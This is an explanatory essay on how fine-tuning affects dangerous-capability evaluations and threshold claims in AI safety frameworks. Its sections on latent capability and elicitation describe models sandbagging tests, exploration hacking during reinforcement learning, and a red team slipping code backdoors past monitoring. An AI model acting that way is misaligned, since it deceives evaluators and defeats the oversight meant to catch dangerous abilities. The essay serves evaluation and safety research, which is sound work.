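# Task-specific tuning and dangerous-capability thresholds in AI safety frameworks

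## Capability thresholds, benchmark scores and the ways a model can be tuned

Companies that build large AI models test them before release for abilities that could help someone cause mass harm, chiefly in biology and hacking. Several of these companies publish safety frameworks, in which they promise to have stronger safeguards in place once a model reaches a certain level of dangerous ability. The frameworks describe these levels, called capability thresholds, in words. To judge whether a model has reached one, developers rely partly on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers.

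A model's score on a benchmark can vary considerably depending on how the testers word the prompt, what tools and how much computing time they allow, and whether they train the model further beforehand. Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability on a test. Task-specific tuning is the form of elicitation that changes the model most, because the testers train it further on tasks like those in the test before scoring it. The tuned copy can score much higher than the original, and it isn't obvious which score a developer should compare with the capability threshold.

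### From a threshold in words to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with what they could do with the tools of 2021. A novice is anyone with a basic technical background in the field. High requires safeguards before release, and Critical requires them during development as well. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a new version of the framework was on the way. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the system card for OpenAI's November models, which still sorts them into High and Critical. A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes alongside a model.

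The wording of a capability threshold rests on a threat model, which describes who might misuse a model and with what skill, money and access. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) point out that evaluators cannot test the threat directly by watching an amateur try to build a weapon with a model's help, so they use proxy tasks such as exam questions. The researchers add that a word like "meaningfully" must be defined as a precise quantity before anyone can design a test, and that doing so takes an enormous amount of threat modelling.

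The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes OpenAI's proxies for the novice threat. OpenAI assumes that a main obstacle for novices is practical laboratory skill, especially the unwritten knowledge that helps scientists work out why an experiment failed. It therefore tests its models on four sets of troubleshooting questions. Each set has an indicative threshold, a score that the developer sets in advance as a sign that a model may have crossed the capability threshold. All four indicative thresholds are based on the performance of human experts.

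| Test | Questions | Basis of the indicative threshold | Indicative threshold | Best GPT-5.6 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, partly with images | 350 | Roughly the 80th percentile among 36 virologists | 31% | 55.5% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 108 | 80th percentile among 19 PhD scientists | 54% | 43.5% |
| Unwritten knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | The experts' most common answer to each question | 80% | 84.1%, counting refusals as correct |
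| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 156 | 80th percentile among 12 PhD scientists | 36.4% | 48.0% |

Three of the four scores are above their lines, and OpenAI treated the whole GPT-5.6 family as High. It called this a precaution and left open the possibility that laboratory studies with human participants might change the conclusion. No formula determines the classification from the number of scores above their lines. Under the framework, the scores go into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI leaders, which considers them along with everything else it knows. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for deeper study. The company's leadership then accepts or rejects the group's recommendation.

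A developer can also treat a model as having reached a threshold without conclusive evidence. OpenAI treated an earlier product, ChatGPT agent, as High in biology while stating that it had no definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help novices. Other tests have no threshold score. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI on a simulated laboratory task for which it does "not yet have an indicative threshold". Even conclusions drawn from a complete set of scores depend on assumptions that OpenAI describes as hard to test and unable to predict real misuse definitively.

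An evaluation ends in either a rule-out claim, that the model is below a capability threshold, or a rule-in claim, that it has reached one. OpenAI ruled out the Critical level in cybersecurity for GPT-5.6 after the model's most capable version failed to produce working exploits of critical severity against widely used, well-defended software. Less than two months later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), the company ruled in another model at that level, the first it had placed there.

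The two claims may need different benchmark scores. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposes two sets of scores in its *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers who are still behind the leaders. Early warning thresholds are scores below which the developer feels confident that the model lacks the dangerous ability. Hazardous capability indicators are the developer's best estimate of what a model with the ability would score. If a model scores between the two, the developer can make neither claim from the benchmark alone, and a few points gained by tuning can move a model into or out of that range.

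### What fine-tuning does

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Initial training on a large amount of text adjusts these weights so that the model predicts what comes next. Fine-tuning, which comes in two forms, continues adjusting the weights on a smaller, chosen set of material.

In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer supplies a prompt x with a good answer y and changes the weights to raise log p(y | x), the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to that answer. Repeating this over thousands of examples teaches the model to imitate them. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader gives each one a reward, and the trainer changes the weights to raise the average reward. Shah and colleagues describe developers using both methods to teach refusal, either by having the model imitate polite refusals or by rewarding it for the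 harmless one of two possible responses.

The choice between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning matters for dangerous-capability tests because supervised fine-tuning can add new knowledge through example answers containing facts the model has not seen, while reinforcement learning needs the model to sometimes succeed on its own. Suppose a model solves a type of task once in 1,000 tries, and the trainer lets it try each task 64 times. The chance of at least one success on a task is 1 − 0.999^64, or about 6%. On the other 94% of tasks, every attempt fails, and there is nothing to reinforce unless the grader gives partial credit. Reinforcement learning therefore mostly strengthens what the model can already do occasionally, although over a long run the gains can build on one another and take the model well beyond its original ability.

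Anyone who tunes a model on a benchmark has to divide the questions into three splits first. The model learns from the training split. The tuner uses the validation split to make choices along the way, such as when to stop, and the held-out split for the final score. The model must not see the held-out questions earlier. The tuner also must not use them to pick the best of several versions, because the top score among twenty versions, for example, is partly due to luck.

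Dangerous-capability benchmarks are often too small to split well into training and test sets. With 60 questions and a true success rate of 80%, a score has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Setting aside half the questions for training raises the standard error to about 7 points, which is more than the gap between GPT-5.6's best score on the 60-question test and the indicative threshold. This is one practical reason to get training material from other sources.

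A similar division can occur within a single task without any tuning. In one of OpenAI's protein-design tests for the Critical level, the model receives 5,000 labelled sequences and must predict the values for 1,000 held-out ones. The model analyses the labelled examples as a data analyst would, and its weights don't change.

### Five things that "tuned" can mean

A developer that reports testing a "fine-tuned" model may have trained it in any of several ways, which differ in how closely the training resembles the test.

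Training away refusals is the kind of tuning furthest from the test. Released models decline many questions about pathogens or hacking, and a refused question normally counts as a wrong answer. Developers therefore test a "helpful-only" version trained not to refuse, which OpenAI also calls "railfree". Outside evaluators sometimes get access to such versions. For its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risk, tested several variants of one underlying model, including a railfree one that OpenAI never released. Hardly anyone disputes that testing such versions is legitimate. OpenAI's framework calls for a version with a negligible rate of refusals, and Shah and colleagues want tests on models without safeguards that suppress their abilities.

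The effect can be large enough to move a model past a cutoff. On the 60-question test in the table, where the cutoff is 80%, OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.4 scored 65% as it stood and 83.8% when the company counted every refusal as correct. Counting refusals this way requires no training, but it gives only an upper bound, since the model would presumably have got some of those questions wrong.

Training a model to use tools or to answer in the required format is also uncontroversial. On OpenAI's virology test, a response earns credit only if it picks out every true statement and no false one, so a model with a sound knowledge of virology will do badly if it habitually gives a single best answer. Teaching it the format adds nothing to that knowledge. Tools matter even more in hacking tests. Glazunov and Brand (2024), cited by Shah and colleagues, raised scores on one cybersecurity benchmark by up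 to 20 times with tools, written-out reasoning and other techniques. METR's template lists training for tool use among the ordinary steps to avoid underestimating a model.

Opinion starts to divide over training on similar tasks from other sources. A tuner might collect laboratory troubleshooting questions from textbooks or hire scientists to write some, then score the model on a benchmark that none of them came from. The model may well learn real troubleshooting in the process. METR would allow this. Under its template, showing that a task is robustly beyond a model requires the kind of effort that a malicious actor with the full weights might make, including fine-tuning. OpenAI calls fine-tuning the appropriate measure if it is going to release the weights, because anyone can then train the model, and it fine-tuned its open-weight model gpt-oss before releasing it. The principle of matching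 the attacker is widely shared, but Shah and colleagues acknowledge that how far to go is not settled. Some further improvement is always possible, and they think outdoing every likely attacker would probably be too conservative.

Training on the benchmark's own training split is more contentious. The held-out questions are new to the model, so it can't recite their answers. But the same people wrote both sets in the same style and on the same range of topics, and a model can learn those regularities along with the subject. OpenAI acknowledged a version of this problem in the system card for GPT-5.2. Two of its tests of resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, were splits of data the model had trained on, and the company warned that they therefore did not measure how the model would handle new attacks. Familiarity with a test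 makes a model look safer when the test measures a safeguard, as these did, but more dangerous when it measures a dangerous ability. Defenders of the practice can answer that the split is often the best material available for training the skill in question, and that a low score after such training is stronger evidence of inability than a low score without it.

Finally, a model can be trained on the test questions themselves. The presence of test questions or answers in training data is usually called contamination, and it generally happens by accident, when a benchmark is on the web and the developer's data collection picks it up. Nobody counts it as elicitation, because the score then measures memory. Developers guard against it mainly by keeping questions private. OpenAI never published its 60-question set, and for the test on unpublished protocols it had scientists write down procedures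 from their own laboratory work and substantially alter any they had adapted from a publication. Its hacking test is more exposed to contamination because the 63 challenges were publicly available. GPT-5.6's most capable version solved 96.7%. OpenAI chose challenges that one of its earlier models rarely solved, which is evidence that the earlier model wasn't simply recalling answers, but a later model still could be.

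### Three reasons for a low score

Tuning is worth doing only if the untuned score might be too low. A model can score low because it refuses the task, fails to show an ability it has, or lacks the ability.

Refusal is the easiest to detect, since a tester can read the transcripts, but how often a model refuses depends heavily on the variant tested. SecureBio found that an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused the requests in one of its benchmarks. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused all of them. Someone who saw only the updated variant's score would have learned nothing about its ability.

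A latent capability is an ability that a model has but does not show under ordinary prompting. The cause is often mundane, such as an unfamiliar answer format, a tool that the model handles badly or too little time to reason. A more troubling possible cause is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. In its framework, OpenAI asks evaluators who encounter sandbagging to find an elicitation method that overcomes it, or else to assume a conservative upper bound on the model's abilities. Sandbagging is hard to recognise. GPT-5.6 scored slightly below its predecessor on two of the biology tests, which OpenAI attributed to noise in tests that newer models have nearly saturated. When GPT-6.2's results on the High-level biology tests also slipped a little, Mowshowitz worried about sandbagging, though he said that this reflected a general concern more than these particular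 scores. Noise seems the likelier explanation for such small drops, but the scores alone are consistent with either explanation.

If a model lacks an ability, better prompts and fewer refusals won't help, and the ability has to be taught. Tuning is then no longer purely a way of measuring, because training that would bring out a hidden skill can also create one. The distinction is blurry, since a model that solves a task once in fifty tries already has the skill in some sense, and reinforcement learning may make it reliable. Shah and colleagues cite an argument by Jain and colleagues (2023) that fine-tuning only adds a thin layer around abilities the model already had. If that holds for dangerous skills, most of what tuning gains was already latent in the model. The argument is less plausible for long training on material the model has never seen.

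Suppose a model scores 40% on held-out questions before tuning and 60% after. Some of the extra 20 points may come from questions it used to refuse, and some from things it knew but couldn't put in the required form. The original model already had the knowledge needed for both. Some may come from familiarity with the benchmark's style, which wouldn't help anyone plan an attack. And some may come from biology the model learned during tuning. The original model lacks that knowledge, but someone with the weights, the data and enough money could teach it the same material. The threshold decision depends on which causes of the low score the tuning corrected, what it added to the model, and how many of the 20 points came from each.

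## The reasoning from a tuned score to a threshold claim

A developer whose tuned model still fails a dangerous-capability test usually wants to conclude that nobody could do serious harm with the model. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, sets out the assumptions behind that conclusion. It treats a capability evaluation as a way of producing an upper bound on the model's harmful performance in actual use.

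### From the test to the harm

The argument starts with a risk metric, which measures the harm itself. For the novice threat in biology, it might be the share of novices who would succeed at a dangerous project with the model's help. The developer then chooses a proxy task, such as OpenAI's troubleshooting questions, and uses elicitation to find the highest score the model could reach on it. Finally, the developer extrapolates from that score to the risk metric.

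In the essay's example, the risk metric is the number of backdoors, or hidden security holes, that a model would insert into a company's code. Researchers write programming problems as the proxy task, and a red team, acting as the attacker, prompts the model to get backdoors past the monitoring. The researchers then estimate how many would get through in real use.

Tuning is part of the elicitation step and can only fix faults there. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) uses scores on hacking exercises to argue that a model cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice, and it lists faults in the other steps of that argument. A developer under commercial pressure might choose exercises that the model does badly on. Separate scores for finding and exploiting security flaws might miss what a model can do by combining the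 two skills. The human scores used for comparison come from volunteers, whose motives and constraints may differ from those of real attackers.

Tuning can also make extrapolation from a test score to a real task less reliable. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a model that answers 60% of a question set correctly should do about as well on further questions from the same set, but that real tasks don't come from a standard set. Training on similar questions directly raises the score on the set, but the tuned score can't show whether performance on the real task rises by as much.

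### Attackers, and models that hold back

Redwood Research distinguishes two purposes of elicitation that use much the same techniques. One of them, human-bounding elicitation, sets a limit on what a person could get out of a model by prompting it, giving it tools or fine-tuning it. The evaluators stand in for the attacker, and the limit holds if they have more labour and skill than the attacker. A red team of 100 full-time contractors probably has more of both than the lone terrorists it represents. No red team can stand in for everyone who might work on a model in the years after its weights are published, but a developer that keeps the weights secure can repeat the tests as tuning methods improve.

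Generalization-bounding elicitation puts an upper bound on what the model might do by itself, in case something in real use triggers dangerous behaviour that never appeared in testing. Evaluators then have to show that the model isn't performing below its full ability, rather than match an attacker's resources.

Barnett and Thiergart deny that evaluations can establish upper bounds on ability, because no principled method tells an evaluator when elicitation is complete. They cite the hacking benchmark on which Glazunov and Brand raised scores with better tools. GPT-4 Turbo first exploited 5% of one class of flaw, then 71% with the new tools, and all of them when it could try repeatedly. For misuse, though, Barnett and Thiergart come close to Redwood's position. They concede that only the abilities people can extract matter, so evaluators who do better than every attacker could in principle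 assess the risk. They are more pessimistic about models acting autonomously, since a model might use abilities that its evaluators never found. They also warn that fine-tuning gives evaluators an advantage only until someone steals or publishes the weights.

### How far apart the training and test sets should be

If a model might hold back, a developer can prompt a helpful-only version, which has been trained not to refuse. This works if that training has also removed the model's other reasons for underperforming. The training would probably remove a general aversion to harmful tasks, because the aversion would show up often during it. It might not remove sandbagging, because a model could sandbag only on a few strategically important tests.

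The alternative is to tune the model on the dangerous task itself. Redwood Research divides the case for doing so into two claims. The first is that a model that would underperform on the test set would also underperform on the training set. The second is that training removes this underperformance, so that none remains on the test set. The second claim requires that holding back lower the model's reward or raise its training loss, and that training change the model's behavior in response.

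The claim about the two sets is easy to defend if both are large random samples from one pool, but dangerous-capability tests rarely have such a pool. Redwood imagines ten dangerous tasks, five for training and five for testing, with collusion between AI systems among the test tasks. A model that sandbags only on collusion would behave perfectly throughout training, so the training would not remove the sandbagging. If the collusion task had been in the training half, the developer would have had no held-out task for measuring collusion.

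Making the two sets more alike creates a different problem, because the tuning may then teach the skill it was meant to reveal. Training could probably make even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, misbehave whenever the date 2024 appears in its prompt, so success after such training is no evidence that a model already had the skill. If the developer makes the sets less alike to avoid teaching the skill, the model may hold back only on the test. The essay does not identify a degree of similarity that avoids both problems. The dilemma matters less for misuse, because an attacker with the same material could also teach the model the skill, which makes the risk real. But when the concern is what the untuned model might do by itself, a skill that the evaluators taught it is a false alarm.

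Training may not remove underperformance. Human demonstrations may be worse than what the model could do with its own methods. In RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human participants did, so imitating people might make the agents worse. Expert demonstrations are also expensive, and a handful may not be enough. Goemans and colleagues add that a state might have better training data than the evaluators, such as a private database of software vulnerabilities, and suggest cautious thresholds to allow for this.

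A model could also resist more actively. It might imitate the demonstrations in training, then recognise its own writing during the test and deliberately underperform. In reinforcement learning, it might avoid trying good strategies, which leaves the trainer none to reward. Redwood Research thinks overseers could often counter this behaviour, known as exploration hacking, by telling the model which strategy to try. It also expects that training on a small number of examples would overcome ordinary sandbagging, since "do not sandbag" is a simple rule to learn, much like "do not refuse". It treats the effectiveness of tuning as an empirical question. *The Elicitation Game* provides some encouraging evidence, as researchers hid an ability in a model and, on a coding task, only fine-tuning brought it out.

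### Whether enough tuning would pass any test

Critics of tuned tests object that enough training would saturate any benchmark. A model fine-tuned on a billion words of virology papers will presumably score higher on virology questions, even if it had already seen the papers. If every model passes after tuning, we learn nothing about a model from its pass.

This is correct for unlimited tuning on a test of knowledge. It is less convincing for long practical tasks, where good training examples are scarce, and for abilities beyond human experts, where there may be none. But the objection doesn't depend on tuning being able to saturate every benchmark. If tuning lets even some harmless models pass, a pass is harder to interpret.

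The usual reply is to limit the tuning to the data, skill and budget that the threat model gives the attacker. If a company offers a model only through its own servers and sells no fine-tuning, users can't change the weights, so a score that depends on teaching the model new material overstates what they could get from it. If the company does sell fine-tuning, users can teach the model whatever gets past the company's filters. Anyone who steals or downloads the weights can train the model freely, so if the tuned model passes the test, someone in the threat model could build a version that passes too.

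The score should therefore be reported with its limits. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academic papers report AI abilities, argues that a capability claim without its elicitation conditions is a claim about one testing configuration. *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* argues that testing should include tuned versions, because companies underestimate the risk if they never see how capable specialised training can make a model.

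Setting the budget is hard, however, because nobody knows exactly what data and expertise attackers have. Barnett and Thiergart note that the abilities of the most capable states are classified. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) credits OpenAI with linking its elicitation effort to attackers' resources, but suggests that the company disclose the resources it assumes and how much computing it uses for fine-tuning. A budget also goes out of date as training gets cheaper, and a developer can't withdraw weights it has already published.

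Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind admit that "there is no clear boundary about how much elicitation should be done". For the most demanding cases, Goemans and colleagues propose that evaluators continue until the gains diminish and no known method would predictably bring a large improvement. Guidelines from METR (2024) take a similar approach to individual failures. Evaluators record the reason for each failed run, and a failure can count if, for example, they tried to fix the same problem on a separate development set and couldn't. Both rules help to show that the evaluators made a serious effort, but not that they have thought of everything an attacker would, or that an attacker would go to as much trouble.

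Even a perfectly chosen budget specifies only how much tuning to do, not what to tune for. An attacker would train the model for his project, with no reason to target the benchmark.

### What a pass or a fail is worth

*Dangerous capability tests should be harder* argues that, even without tuning, a model that fails an easy test is probably safe, but passing one doesn't show that it is dangerous. A model that can't troubleshoot a protocol for an expert is unlikely to be much use to a novice, but one that can might still be little help to someone who doesn't know what to ask or how to carry out the advice. The essay favours a randomised trial in which non-experts attempt an entire, relatively harmless project, half of them with an AI mentor. It also notes that a model might do better on troubleshooting after fine-tuning on similar questions.

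An invented example shows how tuning affects the asymmetry. Suppose 20 of 100 models are dangerous. Without tuning, dangerous models pass the test 70% of the time and safe ones 10% of the time. With tuning, the rates rise to 95% and 40%.

| Invented example | Untuned test | Tuned test |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models that pass, out of 20 | 14 | 19 |
| Safe models that pass, out of 80 | 8 | 32 |
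| Chance of danger after a pass | 64% | 37% |
| Dangerous models that fail, out of 20 | 6 | 1 |
| Safe models that fail, out of 80 | 72 | 48 |
| Chance of danger after a fail | 7.7% | 2.0% |

Each chance is the number of dangerous models with a given result divided by the number of all models with that result. For a model that fails the tuned test, for example, it is 1/(1 + 48), or 2.0%. Tuning strengthens the rule-out claim because five dangerous models that failed the untuned test now pass, and only one still fails. It weakens the rule-in claim because 24 safe models that failed the untuned test now pass too.

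Other assumptions would reverse either result. If some dangerous models sandbag in a way that survives tuning, so that only 75% of dangerous models pass the tuned test, the chance of danger after a tuned fail is 9.4%, which is higher than without tuning. It is also higher, at 11%, if tuning is so heavy that 90% of safe models pass. Saturation therefore undermines rule-out claims as well as rule-in claims, unless practically every dangerous model passes after tuning.

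Tuning can also strengthen the rule-in claim. If it mostly removes refusals and formatting errors, models without the skill will gain little from it. If only 12% of safe models pass after tuning, the chance that a passing model is dangerous is 66%, slightly higher than the 64% without tuning. A developer could get a similar effect by raising the cutoff for tuned models. If 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones cleared the higher cutoff, both claims would be stronger than without tuning. But it is hard to know where to set the cutoff. A human expert's score is little help, because it doesn't show how well safe models do after tuning.

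Which models count as dangerous depends on the threat model. Perhaps 20 of the 32 safe models that pass after tuning really have learned the skill, and an attacker with the weights could train them in the same way. If the developer plans to publish the weights, those 20 count as dangerous. The chance that a model that passes after tuning is dangerous is then 39 in 51, or 76%.

A developer that runs both tests doesn't have to accept the weaker rule-in claim. Under the original assumptions, and if tuning never turns a pass into a fail, 22 models pass both tests, and each still has a 64% chance of being dangerous. Another 29 pass only after tuning, and five of them (17%) are dangerous, which is slightly below the 20% chance before any testing. The tuned figure of 37% averages these two groups, so publishing only the tuned result would hide which group a model is in.

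These calculations assume the pass or fail is correct, but a model can fail a handful of trials by luck. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, treat a rule-out claim as a statistical test. The developer names a success rate p₀ that would be dangerous and checks whether n independent trials are enough to conclude that the true rate is lower. If every trial fails, drawing that conclusion at the usual 5% error level requires (1 − p₀)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which means 59 trials for a dangerous rate of 5% and 299 for a rate of 1%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi find that several widely cited negative results came from tests too weak to support the policy claims that accompanied them. Checking the evidence as it accumulates can reduce the number of trials by up to 40% on average when the ability is truly absent. More trials can't make up for poor tuning, because 299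 failures by a badly tuned copy limit only that copy's estimated success rate.

### Dividing up a score gain

In the earlier example, a model went from 40% to 60% on held-out questions. A developer could estimate how much each change contributed to the 20-point gain by testing intermediate versions, each with one more change than the last. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has a checklist for elicitation experiments that includes an appropriate baseline and attention to differences between training and test data. The scores below are invented.

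| Version tested | Score | Gain in points | What the gain estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 40% | – | – |
| Helpful-only model | 47% | 7 | Refusals removed |
| Helpful-only model, tuned on harmless questions from another field in the same answer format | 51% | 4 | Format learned |
| The same, then lightly tuned on a few examples from the dangerous field | 56% | 5 | Ability brought out |
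| The same, then tuned on the full training set | 60% | 4 | Ability taught |

The helpful-only run isolates the effect of refusals, provided that the training against refusal included no biology. The model learns how to answer from the harmless questions without learning the subject. It is harder to tell whether tuning brought out an ability the model already had or taught it a new one. The light tuning rests on the assumption that a few examples can bring out existing knowledge but can't teach much.

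Experiments support that idea. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, researchers trained only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, and recovered up to half of the improvement that full fine-tuning gave. Training thousands to tens of thousands of parameters recovered 95%. So few parameters can't hold much new knowledge, which means most of the ability must already have been in the model. Restricting the number of parameters is another way to do the light tuning. Either version will miss latent ability that takes more training to bring out, and either could teach the model something new if it lacks only a fact or two.

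Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a measure of how much a model learns in training that carries over to new examples. For n training examples, it is

EDL = Σᵢ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n · L_test(θ*)

Here ℓ is the model's loss on a correct answer, −log p(y | x), measured just before the model trains on that answer. θᵢ₋₁ denotes the weights at that point, and θ* denotes the final weights. L_test is the final model's average loss on new examples. If the training answers are random, the expected total is zero, because nothing the model memorises helps on new questions. Experimenters can therefore use random answers to check the measurement.

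When a model already has an ability, a few examples can be enough to show it which skill to use. Teaching a new ability tends to follow a different pattern. If a subject consists of 50 separate facts and each example covers one at random, covering them all takes about 225 examples on average, and the benefit per example can rise as coverage nears completion. Donoway and colleagues warn that learning the output format also produces rapid early gains, which evaluators could mistake for latent ability, so they recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer. These patterns come from deliberately simple models, but *Bits That Count* also reports experiments on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and other tasks in which bringing out an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one. Dangerous skills such as laboratory troubleshooting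 may be harder to classify, since a model could know most of the facts and still need to learn how to combine them.

Some of the last four points in the table may also come from familiarity with the benchmark's style. To check, the developer could test the lightly and fully tuned versions on a second set of questions by different writers. If full tuning adds four points on the benchmark but only one on the new questions, about three of the four probably come from familiarity.

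Detecting differences this small requires a large test. Two independent runs would need about 1,250 questions each for a four-point gain to be twice its standard error. If both versions answer the same questions and get different results on 12% of them, about 300 questions are enough. Many dangerous-capability tests are smaller than that. The division also depends somewhat on the order of the runs, because a model may refuse a question that it would have answered in the wrong format anyway.

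The split can still change the decision. If the cutoff is 58%, only the fully tuned version reaches it. A developer that keeps the weights secure and doesn't sell fine-tuning could base a rule-out claim on the 56%, though a two-point margin is well within the noise on most of these tests. A developer about to publish the weights would also have to count the last four points, unless that gain disappeared on the questions written by other people.

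## Comparisons across many models before and after equal tuning

Some models are more prepared for a benchmark than others because developers choose different training data. Some developers mix exam-style questions into the initial training, and others choose data partly by checking which mixture raises benchmark scores. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) calls such practices training on the test task. Unlike contamination, they don't require the model to have seen any test question. The researchers consider them acceptable, or at least unavoidable. To measure the effect on scores, they gave many models the same further training and compared the models before and after.

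### Older and newer models on equal terms

The study covers 56 base models, which have had only their initial training, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. The two main benchmarks are MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of word problems in school mathematics. Around the end of 2023, developers' technical reports began to mention practices such as adding question-and-answer data to the initial training, so the researchers counted models from after November 2023 as newer. They then fitted this equation to the scores:

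A = α · max(0, log C − cₑ) + θN + r + ε

A is a model's accuracy, r is the accuracy of random guessing, and ε is noise. C is the amount of computation used in initial training, which the researchers estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (pieces of words) in the training text. Models do no better than guessing until log C reaches cₑ, and α is the rate at which they improve beyond that point. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average advantage of a newer model over an older one with the same C.

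The newer models' advantage was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then tuned every model on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks and, separately, on about 600,000 mathematics problems. The gap shrank to about half a point on each benchmark, which was not statistically significant. Most of the narrowing came from improvements in the older models, and many that had scored at about chance level gained ten points or more.

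Models trained with more compute still scored higher after tuning, and compute predicted the scores more closely than before, which suggests that the tuning had not simply drowned out the differences between models. The researchers also reproduced the gap by tuning copies of the older models, which then scored 9 points higher than the originals on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K. When they then tuned both groups, the difference fell to 0.6 points.

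The conclusion that preparation caused the original gap depends on two assumptions. The first is that tuning a finished model has much the same effect as including similar material in its initial training. The researchers tested this with a classifier that was given only each model's compute and score. It distinguished newer models from older ones with 65% accuracy on MMLU and 74% on GSM8K. After the older models were tuned, its accuracy fell to about 52%, close to chance. The second assumption, that the tuning was long enough to bring every model to the same level of preparation, is harder to check.

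The newer models' lead on MMLU came mostly from skill at multiple choice, and they don't seem to have known more than the older models. MMLU usually lists four options and asks for a letter. In a cloze test, the model sees only the question, and the option it gives the highest probability counts as its answer. Switching MMLU to cloze questions cut the gap from 6.8 points to 0.8. ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, two benchmarks that normally use the cloze method, showed hardly any gap until the researchers rewrote them as multiple choice, and then the newer models led by 11 or 12 points.

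The GSM8K result is harder to interpret. Tuning on hundreds of thousands of mathematics problems may well teach a small model some mathematics, and the study has no equivalent of the cloze test to separate that from familiarity with the task. The newer models did solve more problems as released, so equal scores after tuning show that the older models could catch up without showing that the earlier lead was illusory.

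### A fixed cutoff and a prepared model

Keeping the test questions secret doesn't solve this problem. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues repeated the analysis on newer benchmarks, including GPQA, a restricted-access set of difficult science questions.

| Benchmark | Gap between newer and older models before tuning | Size of the gap after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 points | 0.5 points |
| GSM8K | 19.1 points | 0.5 points |
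| GPQA | 1.4 points | 0.2 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.6 points | 2.4 points |
| MATH, hardest level | 1.6 points | 1.3 points |

On GPQA, the newer models' lead disappeared after tuning, although they are unlikely to have seen the questions. Tuning was less effective on MMLU-Pro and MATH, where the remaining gaps were statistically significant. This may be partly because MMLU-Pro offers ten options per question, while most of the tuning questions had four. When the researchers cut MMLU-Pro to four options, the remaining gap fell to 1.6 points and was no longer significant.

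Results were similar for 36 chat models, which are closer to what companies release. After tuning, the newer models' lead shrank from 6 points to 0.1 on MMLU and from 15 points to 2.7 on GSM8K.

A model could also have been trained on questions like those in OpenAI's private 60-question set, where GPT-5.6 scored only about four points above the indicative threshold. An advantage as large as the one on MMLU would account for the whole margin, though these studies didn't measure the effect on dangerous-capability tests. A fixed cutoff also becomes easier to pass if each new generation of models has had more training on that type of question, even if their knowledge of biology doesn't improve.

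*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats deliberate training on a public leaderboard's datasets as a form of election manipulation and computes how many of them a developer would have to train on to come first. A developer near a capability threshold has little reason to raise its score this way, since a higher score brings expensive safeguards. But ordinary commercial training on science questions could still raise the score. The developer would then have a reason to attribute the increase to familiarity and would need a comparison like the cloze test to support that explanation.

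Such an explanation doesn't automatically make the model safe. Learning to answer scientists' questions in the form they ask them makes a model more useful to novices too, whereas getting better at choosing among four multiple-choice answers does not.

### Whether benchmarks agree about which model is better

If unequal preparation distorts scores, equal preparation should make model rankings more consistent across benchmarks. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested this in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, using 61 models of up to 14 billion parameters and 24 benchmarks. They tuned each model separately on each benchmark's training split, tried three learning rates (how far each step changes the weights), and used a validation split to choose the best version. They then scored the resulting 1,464 tuned models on the held-out questions.

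Kendall's τ measures agreement between two benchmarks as the share of model pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average across benchmark pairs rose from 0.52 before tuning to 0.76 after. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks agreed on average on the order of about 76% of model pairs before tuning and 88% after. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 benchmark pairs. A single underlying factor accounted for 70% of the variation in scores before tuning and 86% after, and models with more initial training compute tended to score higher on that factor after tuning.

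Zhang and colleagues measure what they call a model's potential, as opposed to its performance as released. Someone choosing a model to adapt for a particular job cares mainly about potential. Zhang and colleagues argue that every model should be tuned before comparison because a ranking on one benchmark then carries over to other tasks. In a 2025 version of their paper, they recommended making equal tuning a default part of benchmarking. In the 2026 version, they still propose it as a standard, but alongside ordinary testing, which is still the way to find out what a model can do immediately.

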